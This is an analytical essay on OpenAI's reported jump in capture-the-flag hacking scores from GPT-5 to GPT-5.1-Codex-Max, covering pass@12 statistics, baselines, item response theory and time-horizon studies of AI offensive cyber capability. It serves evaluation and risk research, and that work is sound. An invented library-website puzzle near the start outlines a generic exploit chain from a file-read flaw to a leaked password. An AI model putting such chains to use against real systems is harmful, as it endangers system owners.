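# What a threefold jump on hacking benchmarks says about offensive cyber risk

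## The reported jump and the test behind it

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle. A contestant solves it by finding a short string of text, called the flag, hidden in a program, a website or an encrypted message. Security students and professionals have long used CTFs for practice and in team competitions. AI companies now use them to measure how well language models can hack, and publish the share of challenges each new model solves. It is less clear what that share indicates about a model's ability to break into real systems, or how large a rise should lead a company to tighten its safeguards.

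Most hacking starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that takes advantage of the flaw. Attackers often succeed with old vulnerabilities that the software's maker has already fixed, because many users are slow to install the fixes. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker doesn't yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. Finding one in well-defended software takes human experts a lot of time and skill, so zero-days often come up in discussions of what AI might change.

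Suppose a CTF consists of a small website for an imaginary library. The instructions include the site's address and a note that the flag is in a file on the server. A contestant finds a catalogue, a staff login page, and a page that displays book covers. The cover page has a vulnerability because it fetches any file a visitor names, without checking that the file is a picture. It can't reach the flag's file, but the contestant can use it to read the site's settings, where someone has left a staff password. The contestant logs in, finds a second flaw in a tool meant for librarians, and uses it to open the flag's file, which contains a line such as "flag{quiet-in-the-stacks}". The contestant submits the line, and a scoring program marks it by comparing it with the correct answer.

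Automatic marking lets a tester run a model on a hundred puzzles without a human judge, but it makes the test somewhat artificial. In the library puzzle, for example, a solution was sure to exist, the contestant had been told what to look for, and nobody was watching for intruders.

A language model by itself only produces text, so to attempt a CTF it needs a harness, software that lets it run commands and use tools. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to write the next command. One complete run of a model on one challenge is an attempt, which OpenAI calls a "rollout". Developers publish the results in a system card, which accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards.

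### OpenAI's statement of December 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published on 10 December 2025, reports that the company's models improved their CTF scores from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5 was a general-purpose model, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was specialised for long programming tasks. Their system cards came out on 7 August and 18 November.

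OpenAI gave the two numbers in a single sentence, as an example of how fast cyber capabilities were advancing. The larger news was a change in its planning. OpenAI expected later models to continue on the same trajectory, so it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cyber capability. The company's Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards required at different levels of dangerous capability, applies "High" in cybersecurity to models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The commitment is a precaution, though readers can easily mistake it for a forecast. An Axios headline from the same day, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, went further than OpenAI, which gave neither a probability nor a date.

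Most of the statement concerns safeguards. OpenAI described training its models to refuse requests for clear abuse, and monitoring its products with systems that can block an answer or pass a request to a less capable model. It was also paying outside specialists to attack these protections as a determined adversary would. Preventing abuse is hard because attackers and defenders draw on much the same knowledge, and a model that can find a flaw for a program's maintainers can also find it for a thief. OpenAI therefore planned a trusted access programme that would give qualifying defenders stronger capabilities than the general public, and it offered selected non-commercial open-source projects free scans by Aardvark, its bug-finding agent. It also announced the Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of security practitioners. Much of this was still being planned, and OpenAI had not yet decided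 which capabilities to offer widely and which to restrict.

OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the "forcing function" behind the jump was the model's ability to work for extended periods. Long working time favours brute-force attacks, in which the attacker tries one thing after another, but Matin expected any defended environment to catch those "pretty easily".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) names improved handling of long tasks as one of the main causes of the higher cybersecurity scores. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hacking tools print so much output that they quickly fill it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained for compaction, which means it summarises its own earlier work so that it can continue past the limit. OpenAI let it use up to ten context windows in the tests.

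### How the test works

The test dates from July 2025. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, a model that could search the web and run code, OpenAI reported that it had rebuilt its collection of CTFs, adding more recent ones and removing those that were trivial or tested no meaningful skill. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new collection than on the old one, so OpenAI warned against comparing the new scores with those in earlier cards and re-ran two older models, o3 and o4-mini, to get a baseline. It also focused on results without web browsing, because a model that can search the web may look up a solution to a public puzzle.

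By OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the collection held over 100 challenges, all publicly available and all supplied with a working environment to run them in. They fall into five categories:

- Web challenges, like the library puzzle, put the flag on a machine that runs vulnerable web software, and the contestant has to break in over the network.
- Reverse engineering means taking apart a supplied program to find the weakness that leads to the flag.
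- In binary and network exploitation, the contestant has to find inputs that make a running program misbehave and release the flag.
- Cryptography challenges protect the flag with encryption.
- A miscellaneous category takes in everything else, from general problem-solving to advanced security techniques.

An expert on OpenAI's staff also assigned each challenge a level of high school, collegiate or professional, judging how much knowledge and skill it demands. For the upper two levels, OpenAI required that a solution chain together at least two exploitation steps and that nobody be able to reach it by pasting in textbook examples. The library puzzle would meet the first requirement but might well fail the second. OpenAI published no human success rates or solving times for these challenges, so the "professional" label is based on an informed opinion about difficulty, not on how working professionals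 performed.

OpenAI gives the model a Linux machine that it operates by typing commands, with common hacking tools installed and a harness to run them. The model attempts each challenge 16 times, and OpenAI reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts solves the challenge.

This is a generous measure. Say a model solves a challenge in c of its 16 attempts. The usual way to calculate pass@12 is to ask how often a random draw of 12 from those 16 attempts would contain at least one success. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n, the formula is

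pass@12 = 1 − C(16 − c, 12) / C(16, 12)

One success in 16 attempts gives a challenge a score of 75%, two give 95%, and five or more give exactly 100%. OpenAI's wording, "the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts", could also describe an even more lenient method, in which the tester picks the most favourable 12 attempts and a single success scores 100%. The overall score is presumably the average over all the challenges.

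So a model can score 76% even if most of its attempts fail. For example, a model with an independent 11% chance of success on every attempt at every challenge would fail about eight times out of nine, but its pass@12 would still be about 75%. Real models are more uneven, solving some challenges nearly every time and others never, but you can't tell the two patterns apart from the score alone.

Pass@12 is a reasonable way to measure danger because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. To measure consistency, OpenAI reported pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, on a separate test of flaws in real web applications. Although pass@12 is lenient, it can still understate what a model can do. In the August card, OpenAI described its results as probable lower bounds because a better harness or other ways of drawing out the model's abilities could raise them substantially.

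### Whether 27% and 76% belong to the same test

In the November card, OpenAI describes the test almost identically but adds that it will now focus on the professional challenges because capabilities have risen. It had previously reported results for all three levels. The 76% is therefore almost certainly a professional-level score.

The level behind the 27% is harder to identify. The August card covers all three levels, both cards show their CTF scores in charts without repeating the percentages in the text, and the December statement doesn't give a level for either number. The 27% is most likely GPT-5's score on the professional challenges. OpenAI used the November test to compare the new model with its earlier ones, and a company that compares two percentages in one sentence has probably taken them from the same comparison. But the three documents don't confirm this, or that the professional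 set contained exactly the same challenges in August and November.

If GPT-5's 27% was an average over all three levels, it included the easier puzzles. GPT-5 then presumably scored lower on the professional level alone, which would make the true jump larger than the reported one. A change in the set of challenges could distort the comparison in either direction. OpenAI also didn't say how many challenges the professional level has. If the three levels are about equal in size, which is a guess, it has about 35, each worth almost three percentage points. One or two lucky solves couldn't explain a gap of 49 points, but small differences between models would mean little on a set of that size.

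The size of the jump also depends on the starting point. In the August card, OpenAI reported that o3, a model from April 2025, had the top professional result on this test, and it found no sign that GPT-5 improved on earlier releases. A month before, it had seen minimal difference between ChatGPT agent and its predecessors. Scores had therefore been roughly flat for several releases, and if 27% is the professional figure, the rise to 76% is smaller from OpenAI's previous best than from GPT-5. The two figures in the December statement are accurate, but they come from a longer series, and OpenAI left out GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1, which came between the two models it compared.

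Even so, more than one model reached the higher level. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, the day after the statement. On its internal cybersecurity tests, which included the same kind of professional CTFs, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 did considerably better than GPT-5 and about as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

OpenAI showed surprisingly little alarm when it first reported the 76%. In the November card, it called the CTF performance strong but still judged the model to be below High. It first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with the model in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The November card also includes findings from Irregular, an outside security company that ran its own hacking challenges on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Irregular rated the model's offensive abilities "similar or slightly reduced" compared with GPT-5, even though the two models were 49 points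 apart on OpenAI's test.

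## What "threefold" means when the score is a percentage

The rise from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is roughly threefold in two senses. The solve rate went up 2.8-fold (76 ÷ 27), and the failure rate went down threefold, from 73% to 24%. The two factors are close only by coincidence. The solve rate also rose by 49 percentage points, and the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose 8.6-fold, from 0.37 (27/73) to 3.17 (76/24).

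### Ratio, difference and odds

All of these calculations are correct, so the choice of figure depends on what someone wants to know. The ratio of solve rates is useful to a criminal who has many possible victims and doesn't care which ones he breaches. On targets like these puzzles, the newer model would get 2.8 successes for every one of GPT-5's. A defender may care more about how many targets the model fails to breach, and that number fell by two thirds. The difference between the solve rates gives the net change, which is 49 more puzzles solved out of every 100.

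Ratios can mislead near the ends of the scale. A model that goes from 1% to 3% has also tripled its solve rate, but it has gained only two points, and a model that starts at 50% can at most double its rate. Odds have no such upper limit, which is why statisticians often use their logarithm as a scale of ability. The middle row of the table shows the reported jump, and the rows above and below it show hypothetical jumps with the same 8.6-fold rise in the odds.

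| Step | Solve rate multiplied by | Failure rate divided by | Difference | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% to 27% | 6.5 | 1.3 | 23 points | 8.6 |
| 27% to 76% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 49 points | 8.6 |
| 76% to 96.4% | 1.3 | 6.7 | 20 points | 8.6 |

If OpenAI's next model improved its odds of solving a task by the same factor, a headline could report either a gain of about a quarter in the solve rate or a nearly sevenfold drop in failures. The 49-point difference is large partly because the two scores lie on either side of 50%, where a given proportional change in the odds moves a percentage the most.

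### From twelve attempts to one

OpenAI's scores are pass@12, so all four figures describe what the models achieve in 12 attempts at each challenge. The figures can be quite different for a single attempt.

If a model has the same chance p of solving a challenge on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Its pass@k is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. A tester doesn't know p and has only a count of c successes in n attempts. Chen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that substituting c/n for p consistently underestimates pass@k, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also show the bias. Chen and colleagues' own estimator, now the standard one, gives the 75% credit for one success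 in 16 attempts, while substituting c/n would give only 54%. For two successes, the figures are 95% and 80%.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test would equal the true value, but it can be far off on any one challenge. If a model solves a challenge on 5% of attempts, its true pass@12 is 46%. In 16 attempts, the model has a 44% chance of no successes, which gives an estimate of 0%, and a 37% chance of exactly one, which gives 75%. Two or more successes give 95% or higher. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says the formula requires independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. OpenAI's n of 16 is only four more than its k of 12, so the estimate for any one challenge is rough, and only averaging over many challenges evens out the errors.

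*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes a test's overall pass@k as the average of the individual problems' curves. The sets of curves that could produce a given score lie between two extreme cases.

Suppose first that all the challenges are equally hard for a given model. A pass@12 of 27% then corresponds to a success rate of about 2.6% on a single attempt, and 76% corresponds to about 11.2%, a 4.3-fold increase. (On the more lenient reading of OpenAI's scoring rule, in which any success in 16 attempts earns full credit, the rates are about 1.9% and 8.5%.) The threefold jump in the benchmark score depends on how many attempts the tester allows. At 100 attempts per challenge, GPT-5 would score 93% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max practically 100%, a rise of only about 7 percentage points.

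Now suppose each model solves a given challenge on every attempt or on none. Extra attempts would make no difference, so the single-attempt rates would equal the pass@12 scores of 27% and 76%.

These cases give the lowest and highest single-attempt success rates that the scores allow. The first few percentage points of reliability on a challenge raise pass@12 the most, so a model can reach a given score with the lowest average success rate when it is equally reliable on every challenge. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's average success rate on one attempt could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 76%. A mixture of the two cases is more realistic. If the model solved half the challenges every time and each of the others on 6% of attempts, it would also score 76% at pass@12, and its single-attempt rate would be 53%.

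For an attacker who can retry freely, the jump matters much less if the challenges are equally hard than if each one is all or nothing. Someone searching a downloaded copy of a program for flaws can work in private, and failed attempts only add time and computing costs. If the challenges are equally hard, this attacker could have matched the newer model's 76% with GPT-5 by making 55 attempts at each challenge instead of 12. Most of the capability then already existed in August, and the jump cut the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 4.5. If each challenge is all or nothing, no number of attempts would have helped GPT-5 with the 73% it couldn't solve, and the newer model put about half of all the challenges within reach for the first time.

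Other attackers get only one try, perhaps because a first mistake inside a monitored network would set off an alarm. For them, the newer model succeeds on 11% of targets in the equal case and 76% in the all-or-nothing case. The independence condition also matters here, because an administrator who notices a break-in attempt can change the passwords or disconnect the machine. Twelve tries at a live target may therefore be worth much less than 12 tries at a puzzle, which stays the same between attempts.

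OpenAI treats this kind of reliability as a separate requirement for High capability. It notes that some detection systems look for large numbers of attempts, and it considers a consistent pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", incompatible with cyber operations at scale. OpenAI measures pass@1 on web applications with CVE-Bench, a public benchmark. The model gets neither the application's source code nor a description of the flaw, though OpenAI's experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did significantly better on CVE-Bench than earlier models, so its single-attempt success rose on at least one kind of task.

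This suggests that the equal-difficulty case underestimates the newer model, but it doesn't give a figure for the CTFs. OpenAI could calculate one from the 16 attempts it already ran on each challenge, because the average of c/16 over the challenges is the pass@1 score.

### How much of the jump could be luck

Two kinds of luck affect the scores. A model may happen to succeed or fail on a particular attempt, and the testers may happen to pick challenges that suit one model better than another. The second kind usually matters more on a small test, and its size depends on the number of professional challenges, which is unpublished.

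Assume there are 30, slightly fewer than a third of the whole collection. If each challenge counts as simply solved or unsolved, and the two models' results are independent, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 30 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 30) ≈ 0.22

The gain is then 49 ± 22 points. The scores are compatible with a true gain of 27 to 71 points, but not with a gain of zero. Even with 15 challenges instead of the guessed 30, the margin would be 31 points, still well short of 49.

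The margin of error is probably too wide. Both models were presumably tested on the same challenges, and each is more likely to fail a challenge that the other failed, so some of the luck in which challenges were chosen cancels out. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved everything that GPT-5 did, the margin shrinks to about 18 points.

A test of this size can't measure the increase as precisely as "threefold" suggests, though the direction of change is much more certain. Under the same assumptions as the 22-point margin, the 2.8-fold rise in the solve rate has a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 5.2, and the 8.6-fold rise in the odds has a range of about 2.7 to 27.

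OpenAI's December statement gave no margin of error for either CTF score. In the GPT-5.2 system card, published a day later, OpenAI says it calculates margins for its pass@1 results with a bootstrap, which means drawing repeatedly at random from the model's existing attempts at each problem and measuring how much the score varies. OpenAI warns that this captures only the variation between attempts at the same problem, and can understate the uncertainty when there are very few problems. For example, if a model always solved 76% of the challenges and never solved the rest, every redraw would give the same score and the bootstrap margin would be zero, even though the model might well have scored 65% or 85% on a different set of 30 challenges.

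These margins can rule out luck as the explanation for the jump, but not a change in how OpenAI ran the test, such as giving one model more time to work.

### The choice of baseline

GPT-5 was a natural baseline because it was the flagship release of August 2025. But if the 27% is a professional-level score, it was a low baseline, because o3 had scored higher. The gap was probably small, since OpenAI described the two models' overall CTF performance as comparable.

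OpenAI hasn't stated o3's score in text, but even a small gap between o3 and GPT-5 would matter. If o3 solved 33%, two more puzzles out of 30 than GPT-5, the rise to 76% would be 2.3-fold instead of 2.8-fold. The difference would be 43 percentage points, and the odds would rise 6.4-fold. A gap of two puzzles could easily be chance. But if the two models were equally good, the best estimate of their shared level would be somewhere between their scores, so 27% would still be too low a baseline.

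Starting from o3 also lengthens the period from about three months to seven, so a trend line through August and November alone would be much steeper than one that began in April.

An intermediate model splits the rise from August to November into two parts of similar size. On 15 September 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 optimised for programming. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports a "significant improvement" on CTFs without giving a figure, but the chart in OpenAI's November card shows the model at about 50%.

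| Comparison | Solve rates | Solve rate multiplied by | Difference | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 27% to 76% | 2.8 | 49 points | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5-Codex | 27% to 50% | 1.9 | 23 points | 2.7 |
| GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 50% to 76% | 1.5 | 26 points | 3.2 |

Nearly half of the 49 points therefore came within six weeks, from a variant of GPT-5. The last row is arguably the fairest comparison because it compares two specialised coding models. A 1.5-fold rise in two months sounds less dramatic than a threefold rise in three, but it's still a big improvement, with failures cut by about half. The evidence for each gain is weaker than the evidence for the total gain. On 30 challenges with independent results, the September gain would be 23 ± 24 points and the November gain 26 ± 24, so each is close to what luck could produce. If both models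 in each comparison faced the same challenges, the margins could be as small as 15 or 16 points, and both gains would then look real.

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, its general-purpose successor, would also help because it would leave out the switch to a specialised coding model. OpenAI hasn't written out GPT-5.1's CTF score, but the GPT-5.2 card allows a rough comparison on CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2 scored eight points above GPT-5.1 and 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which puts GPT-5.1 19 points behind the coding model. If the CTF scores followed the same pattern, the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 was clearly smaller than the one OpenAI chose to report.

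## Separating a model's ability from a test's difficulty

OpenAI's models scored much lower on its rebuilt CTF collection than on the old one, though the models hadn't changed. A solve rate depends on the puzzles as well as the model, so neither 27% nor 76% measures ability alone. Exam designers have the same problem, because a mark of 60% on a hard paper may reflect more knowledge than 80% on an easy one. They developed item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale from the pattern of right and wrong answers. AI researchers now use it with models as the test-takers and puzzles as the questions, or "items".

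### The two formulas

The simplest version of IRT gives each model an ability θ and each challenge a difficulty b. The chance that the model solves the challenge is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The probability of success, P, depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the challenge's difficulty, b. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 95% of the time if it is three units higher. The formula is equivalent to ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b, so ability and difficulty are both measured in log-odds. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every challenge by e, or about 2.7.

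This is the one-parameter model, because each challenge has only a difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5. A cryptography puzzle that depends on a single mathematical insight might have a high a. A puzzle that requires guessing which of 50 files matters would have a low one, since luck can make a strong model fail or a weak one succeed.

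The choice of formula can change the ranking of models. If two models each solve 20 of the same 40 challenges, the one-parameter formula gives them equal ability. The two-parameter formula weights each success by the challenge's discrimination, so the model that solved the more discriminating challenges ranks higher. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theories of capability behind AI evaluations, warns that such estimates are easy to misread if nobody states which theory is in use.

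Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program has to estimate them together. It starts from a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each challenge, then searches for the values of θ and b that make those results most probable. In the one-parameter model, the best-fitting values make the predicted number of solves match the actual number for every AI model and every challenge.

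This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, as long as another model took both tests or the tests share some challenges. Suppose model A solves 76% of one set of challenges, model B solves 31% of another, and model C, which attempted both, solves 76% of the first and 5% of the second. C is as good as A and clearly worse than B, so B is more able than A despite its lower score. If the challenges within each set are equally hard, the second set is 4.1 units harder than the first, and B is 2.15 units more able than A.

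### The reported jump as a gain in ability

If all of OpenAI's challenges are equally hard, the newer model's gain in ability is the natural logarithm of the 8.6-fold rise in the odds of solving one, which is 2.15. On a harder set where GPT-5 solved 5%, the same gain would take the newer model to 31%, a sixfold rise. On an easier set where GPT-5 solved 76%, it would take the newer model to 96%, a rise of about a quarter. The threefold jump is therefore partly a result of how hard OpenAI's challenges were for GPT-5.

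These figures use pass@12. For single attempts, the success rates at equal difficulty are about 2.6% and 11.2%, a gain of only 1.56 log-odds.

Real puzzles aren't equally hard, and this makes a surprisingly large difference to the estimate. Suppose a third of the challenges have a difficulty of −2, a third 0 and a third +2. The following solve rates would produce the two reported scores:

| Challenges | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
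|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 61% | 98% |
| Middle third | 17% | 86% |
| Hardest third | 3% | 45% |
| All | 27% | 76% |

The gain in ability is now 3.3 log-odds, which multiplies the odds of solving any one challenge by 28 instead of 8.6. The estimate is larger because a change in ability mostly affects challenges near the model's level. The newer model could gain little on the easiest third because almost all of those challenges were already solved, so it had to improve more on the rest to average 76%.

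Under the one-parameter model, differences in difficulty between challenges can only increase the estimate. A small gain in ability raises the chance of solving a challenge in proportion to P(1 − P). For a given overall score, the average of P(1 − P) is highest when all the challenges are equally hard, so the same rise in score then requires the smallest gain in ability. The 2.15 is therefore a minimum, and we can't tell from the two percentages alone how far above it the real figure is. OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing the results for each challenge.

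### CAISI's capability scale

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the one-parameter model to compare AI systems from different developers. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, CAISI (2026) fitted the one-parameter model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered five domains, which CAISI weighted equally: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI also controlled the harness and the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt.

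CAISI reports ability in points, and a 200-point increase means three times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points.

On this scale, 2.15 log-odds would be about 390 points. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a slightly different conversion, in which 400 points mean tenfold odds. With that conversion, the jump is about 373 points. The "threefold" figure for 200 points is probably 3.16 rounded down.

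The jump doesn't strictly belong on this scale, because OpenAI's CTFs weren't among the 16 benchmarks, but placing it there is a useful check. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-5 would score near 800. Adding the jump would put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, at nearly 1,200, almost 200 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. OpenAI's model is unlikely to have been that far ahead in general ability, so much of the gain was probably specific to hacking, or to OpenAI's way of testing it.

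CAISI's results also show why a score on one benchmark doesn't convert directly into points on the general scale. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's own set of 285 difficult CTFs, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%. If the challenges were all equally hard, those scores would imply a gap of 183 points, but the models are 261 points apart on the general scale. The difference could arise because the CTFs vary in difficulty, and also because GPT-5.5 has a bigger lead in the other four domains.

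CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the CTFs and used IRT to estimate its score on the full set at 32%. This is a common use of IRT, since a full run is expensive and the fitted difficulties indicate how a model would probably do on the challenges it wasn't given.

By July 2026, CAISI was also fitting a separate scale for hacking. GLM-5.2, another downloadable Chinese model, scored level with a US model from December 2025 in general ability and with one from February 2026 in hacking. The hacking scale draws on the CTFs, two older benchmarks and ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model being tested gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

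CAISI's estimate for a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, is based on much less evidence. CAISI produced it with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model on the hacking scale using ExploitBench alone, because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. The estimate has a wider confidence interval than those for other models, and even that interval presumably doesn't account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at building exploits than at other kinds of hacking. OpenAI's professional CTFs would give a similarly rough estimate if there are about 35 of them.

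### Measuring difficulty in expert hours

CAISI infers a challenge's difficulty from how many models solve it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a human expert needs for the task. For most of its tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(ln h − ln t))

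Here t is the expert's time and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This is the two-parameter formula with ln t as the difficulty and ln h as the ability. The main difference from ordinary IRT is that each model gets its own curve, so a belongs to the model instead of the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of the time, so going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two.

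A two-hour horizon refers to the time human experts need for a task, not the time the model spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also be far from even on individual tasks near its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so expert time is a fairly crude measure of difficulty for a model. This pattern of results also lies between the equal-difficulty and all-or-nothing cases for OpenAI's CTFs.

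In July 2025, Peters, a software engineer who paid for the project personally, applied METR's method to hacking. The study used 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from typing a single command to CTFs that had taken leading teams many hours. The best models' horizon was about six minutes and had doubled roughly every five months since 2019.

Peters called this a rough research note, and it had weaknesses. Each model made one attempt at each task, with at most 25 tool calls on the harder CTFs. Only one benchmark, Cybench, came with real human times, taken from the first team to solve each puzzle in the original competition. Peters estimated most of the other times with help from an AI model. The small o4-mini also did slightly better than the larger o3, probably by chance.

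Four months later, in *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) cited OpenAI's jump as a sign of how quickly the field had moved and announced a larger study with Jack Payne. All the longer tasks in the first study had been CTFs, so they planned to add tests based on vulnerabilities in real software. They also planned to repeat each attempt several times and pay a security expert to estimate how long the tasks would take a human.

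Lyptus Research, a non-profit that grew out of this work, published the result in 2026, as Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Ten professional security practitioners took part. *Import AI 452*, 4o4-ai's summary of an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a dataset of 291 tasks with time estimates that these experts calibrated. The study used Peters's five original benchmarks plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which both involve real vulnerabilities, and covered models from GPT-2 in 2019 to those of early 2026.

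Lyptus found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of a little over three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon was much longer when the researchers allowed it more tokens.

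Three hours is far longer than the first study's trend implies. A six-minute horizon that doubles every five months reaches about 18 minutes after eight months, the approximate gap between the newest models in the two studies. Most of the remaining tenfold difference probably comes from the change in method. Peters estimated that the puzzles in InterCode-CTF, a benchmark for beginners, take between 10 seconds and 10 minutes. In the Lyptus study they ranged from 4.5 to 41 minutes, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary.

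If a researcher doubles the estimated time for every task, every model's horizon doubles too, but the doubling time stays the same. This is why studies can agree on the rate of progress while disagreeing widely about what models can do at a given moment.

UK AISI measured the trend independently, with its own tasks and a stricter standard of 80% success. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (UK AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Its November 2025 estimate was eight months. Leaving out any single model kept the newer figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend, though they solved so many of the longest tasks that their horizons are very uncertain.

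UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Even so, its doubling time is close to the 5.7 months that Lyptus found. This agreement is better evidence than the agreement between Lyptus and Peters, because those two shared five benchmarks.

None of these studies gives a hacking horizon for both models in OpenAI's comparison. METR estimated horizons for both, but its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so only some of them involve hacking. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, only 18% longer than GPT-5's, and judged the improvement to be on trend. The horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is rough, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

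To compare this with the CTF scores, we need to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's success rate drops from 80% to 50% when tasks become five times as long. An 18% longer horizon would then add about 0.14 to the log-odds of success, which would have raised a CTF score of 27% to only 30%. A horizon of 350 minutes, the top of METR's range, would have raised it to 45%. The slope is a guess, and METR's curves describe single attempts instead of 12, but small corrections would not bring either estimate up to 76%.

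OpenAI's CTF scores rose much faster than METR's broader measure. The newer model may have improved more at hacking than at other work, or OpenAI's test may have suited it, for example because its use of compaction raised its scores. Irregular's finding that the two models had similar offensive abilities fits the second explanation better, though both could be partly true.

### How well the assumptions hold

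*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several assumptions that researchers have to check before comparing IRT ability estimates across groups of test-takers. For example, a single ability has to account for the results, and the items have to work the same way for every group.

Some evidence supports the idea of a single ability. *Zipbench* (2026) examined 20 language models on each of four benchmarks and found the same pattern on all four. Each model solved most of the easier questions, but its success rate dropped sharply around a certain difficulty, which was higher for stronger models. Apart from some noise, the stronger models solved everything the weaker ones did and more.

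The evidence on hacking is less tidy. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives these scores for three leading US models:

| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57% | 41% | 38% |
| CAISI's CTFs | 66% | 71% | 48% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were almost level at building exploits, but GPT-5.5's solve rate on the CTFs was 22 percentage points higher. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on exploits and slightly behind it on CTFs, though chance could explain the CTF difference. Under the one-parameter model, an AI model with higher ability should do better on both benchmarks, and AI models of equal ability should be level on both. A single ability number for each AI model therefore can't reproduce this table well, and a CTF score alone is a risky basis for judging how good an AI model is at attacking a real browser.

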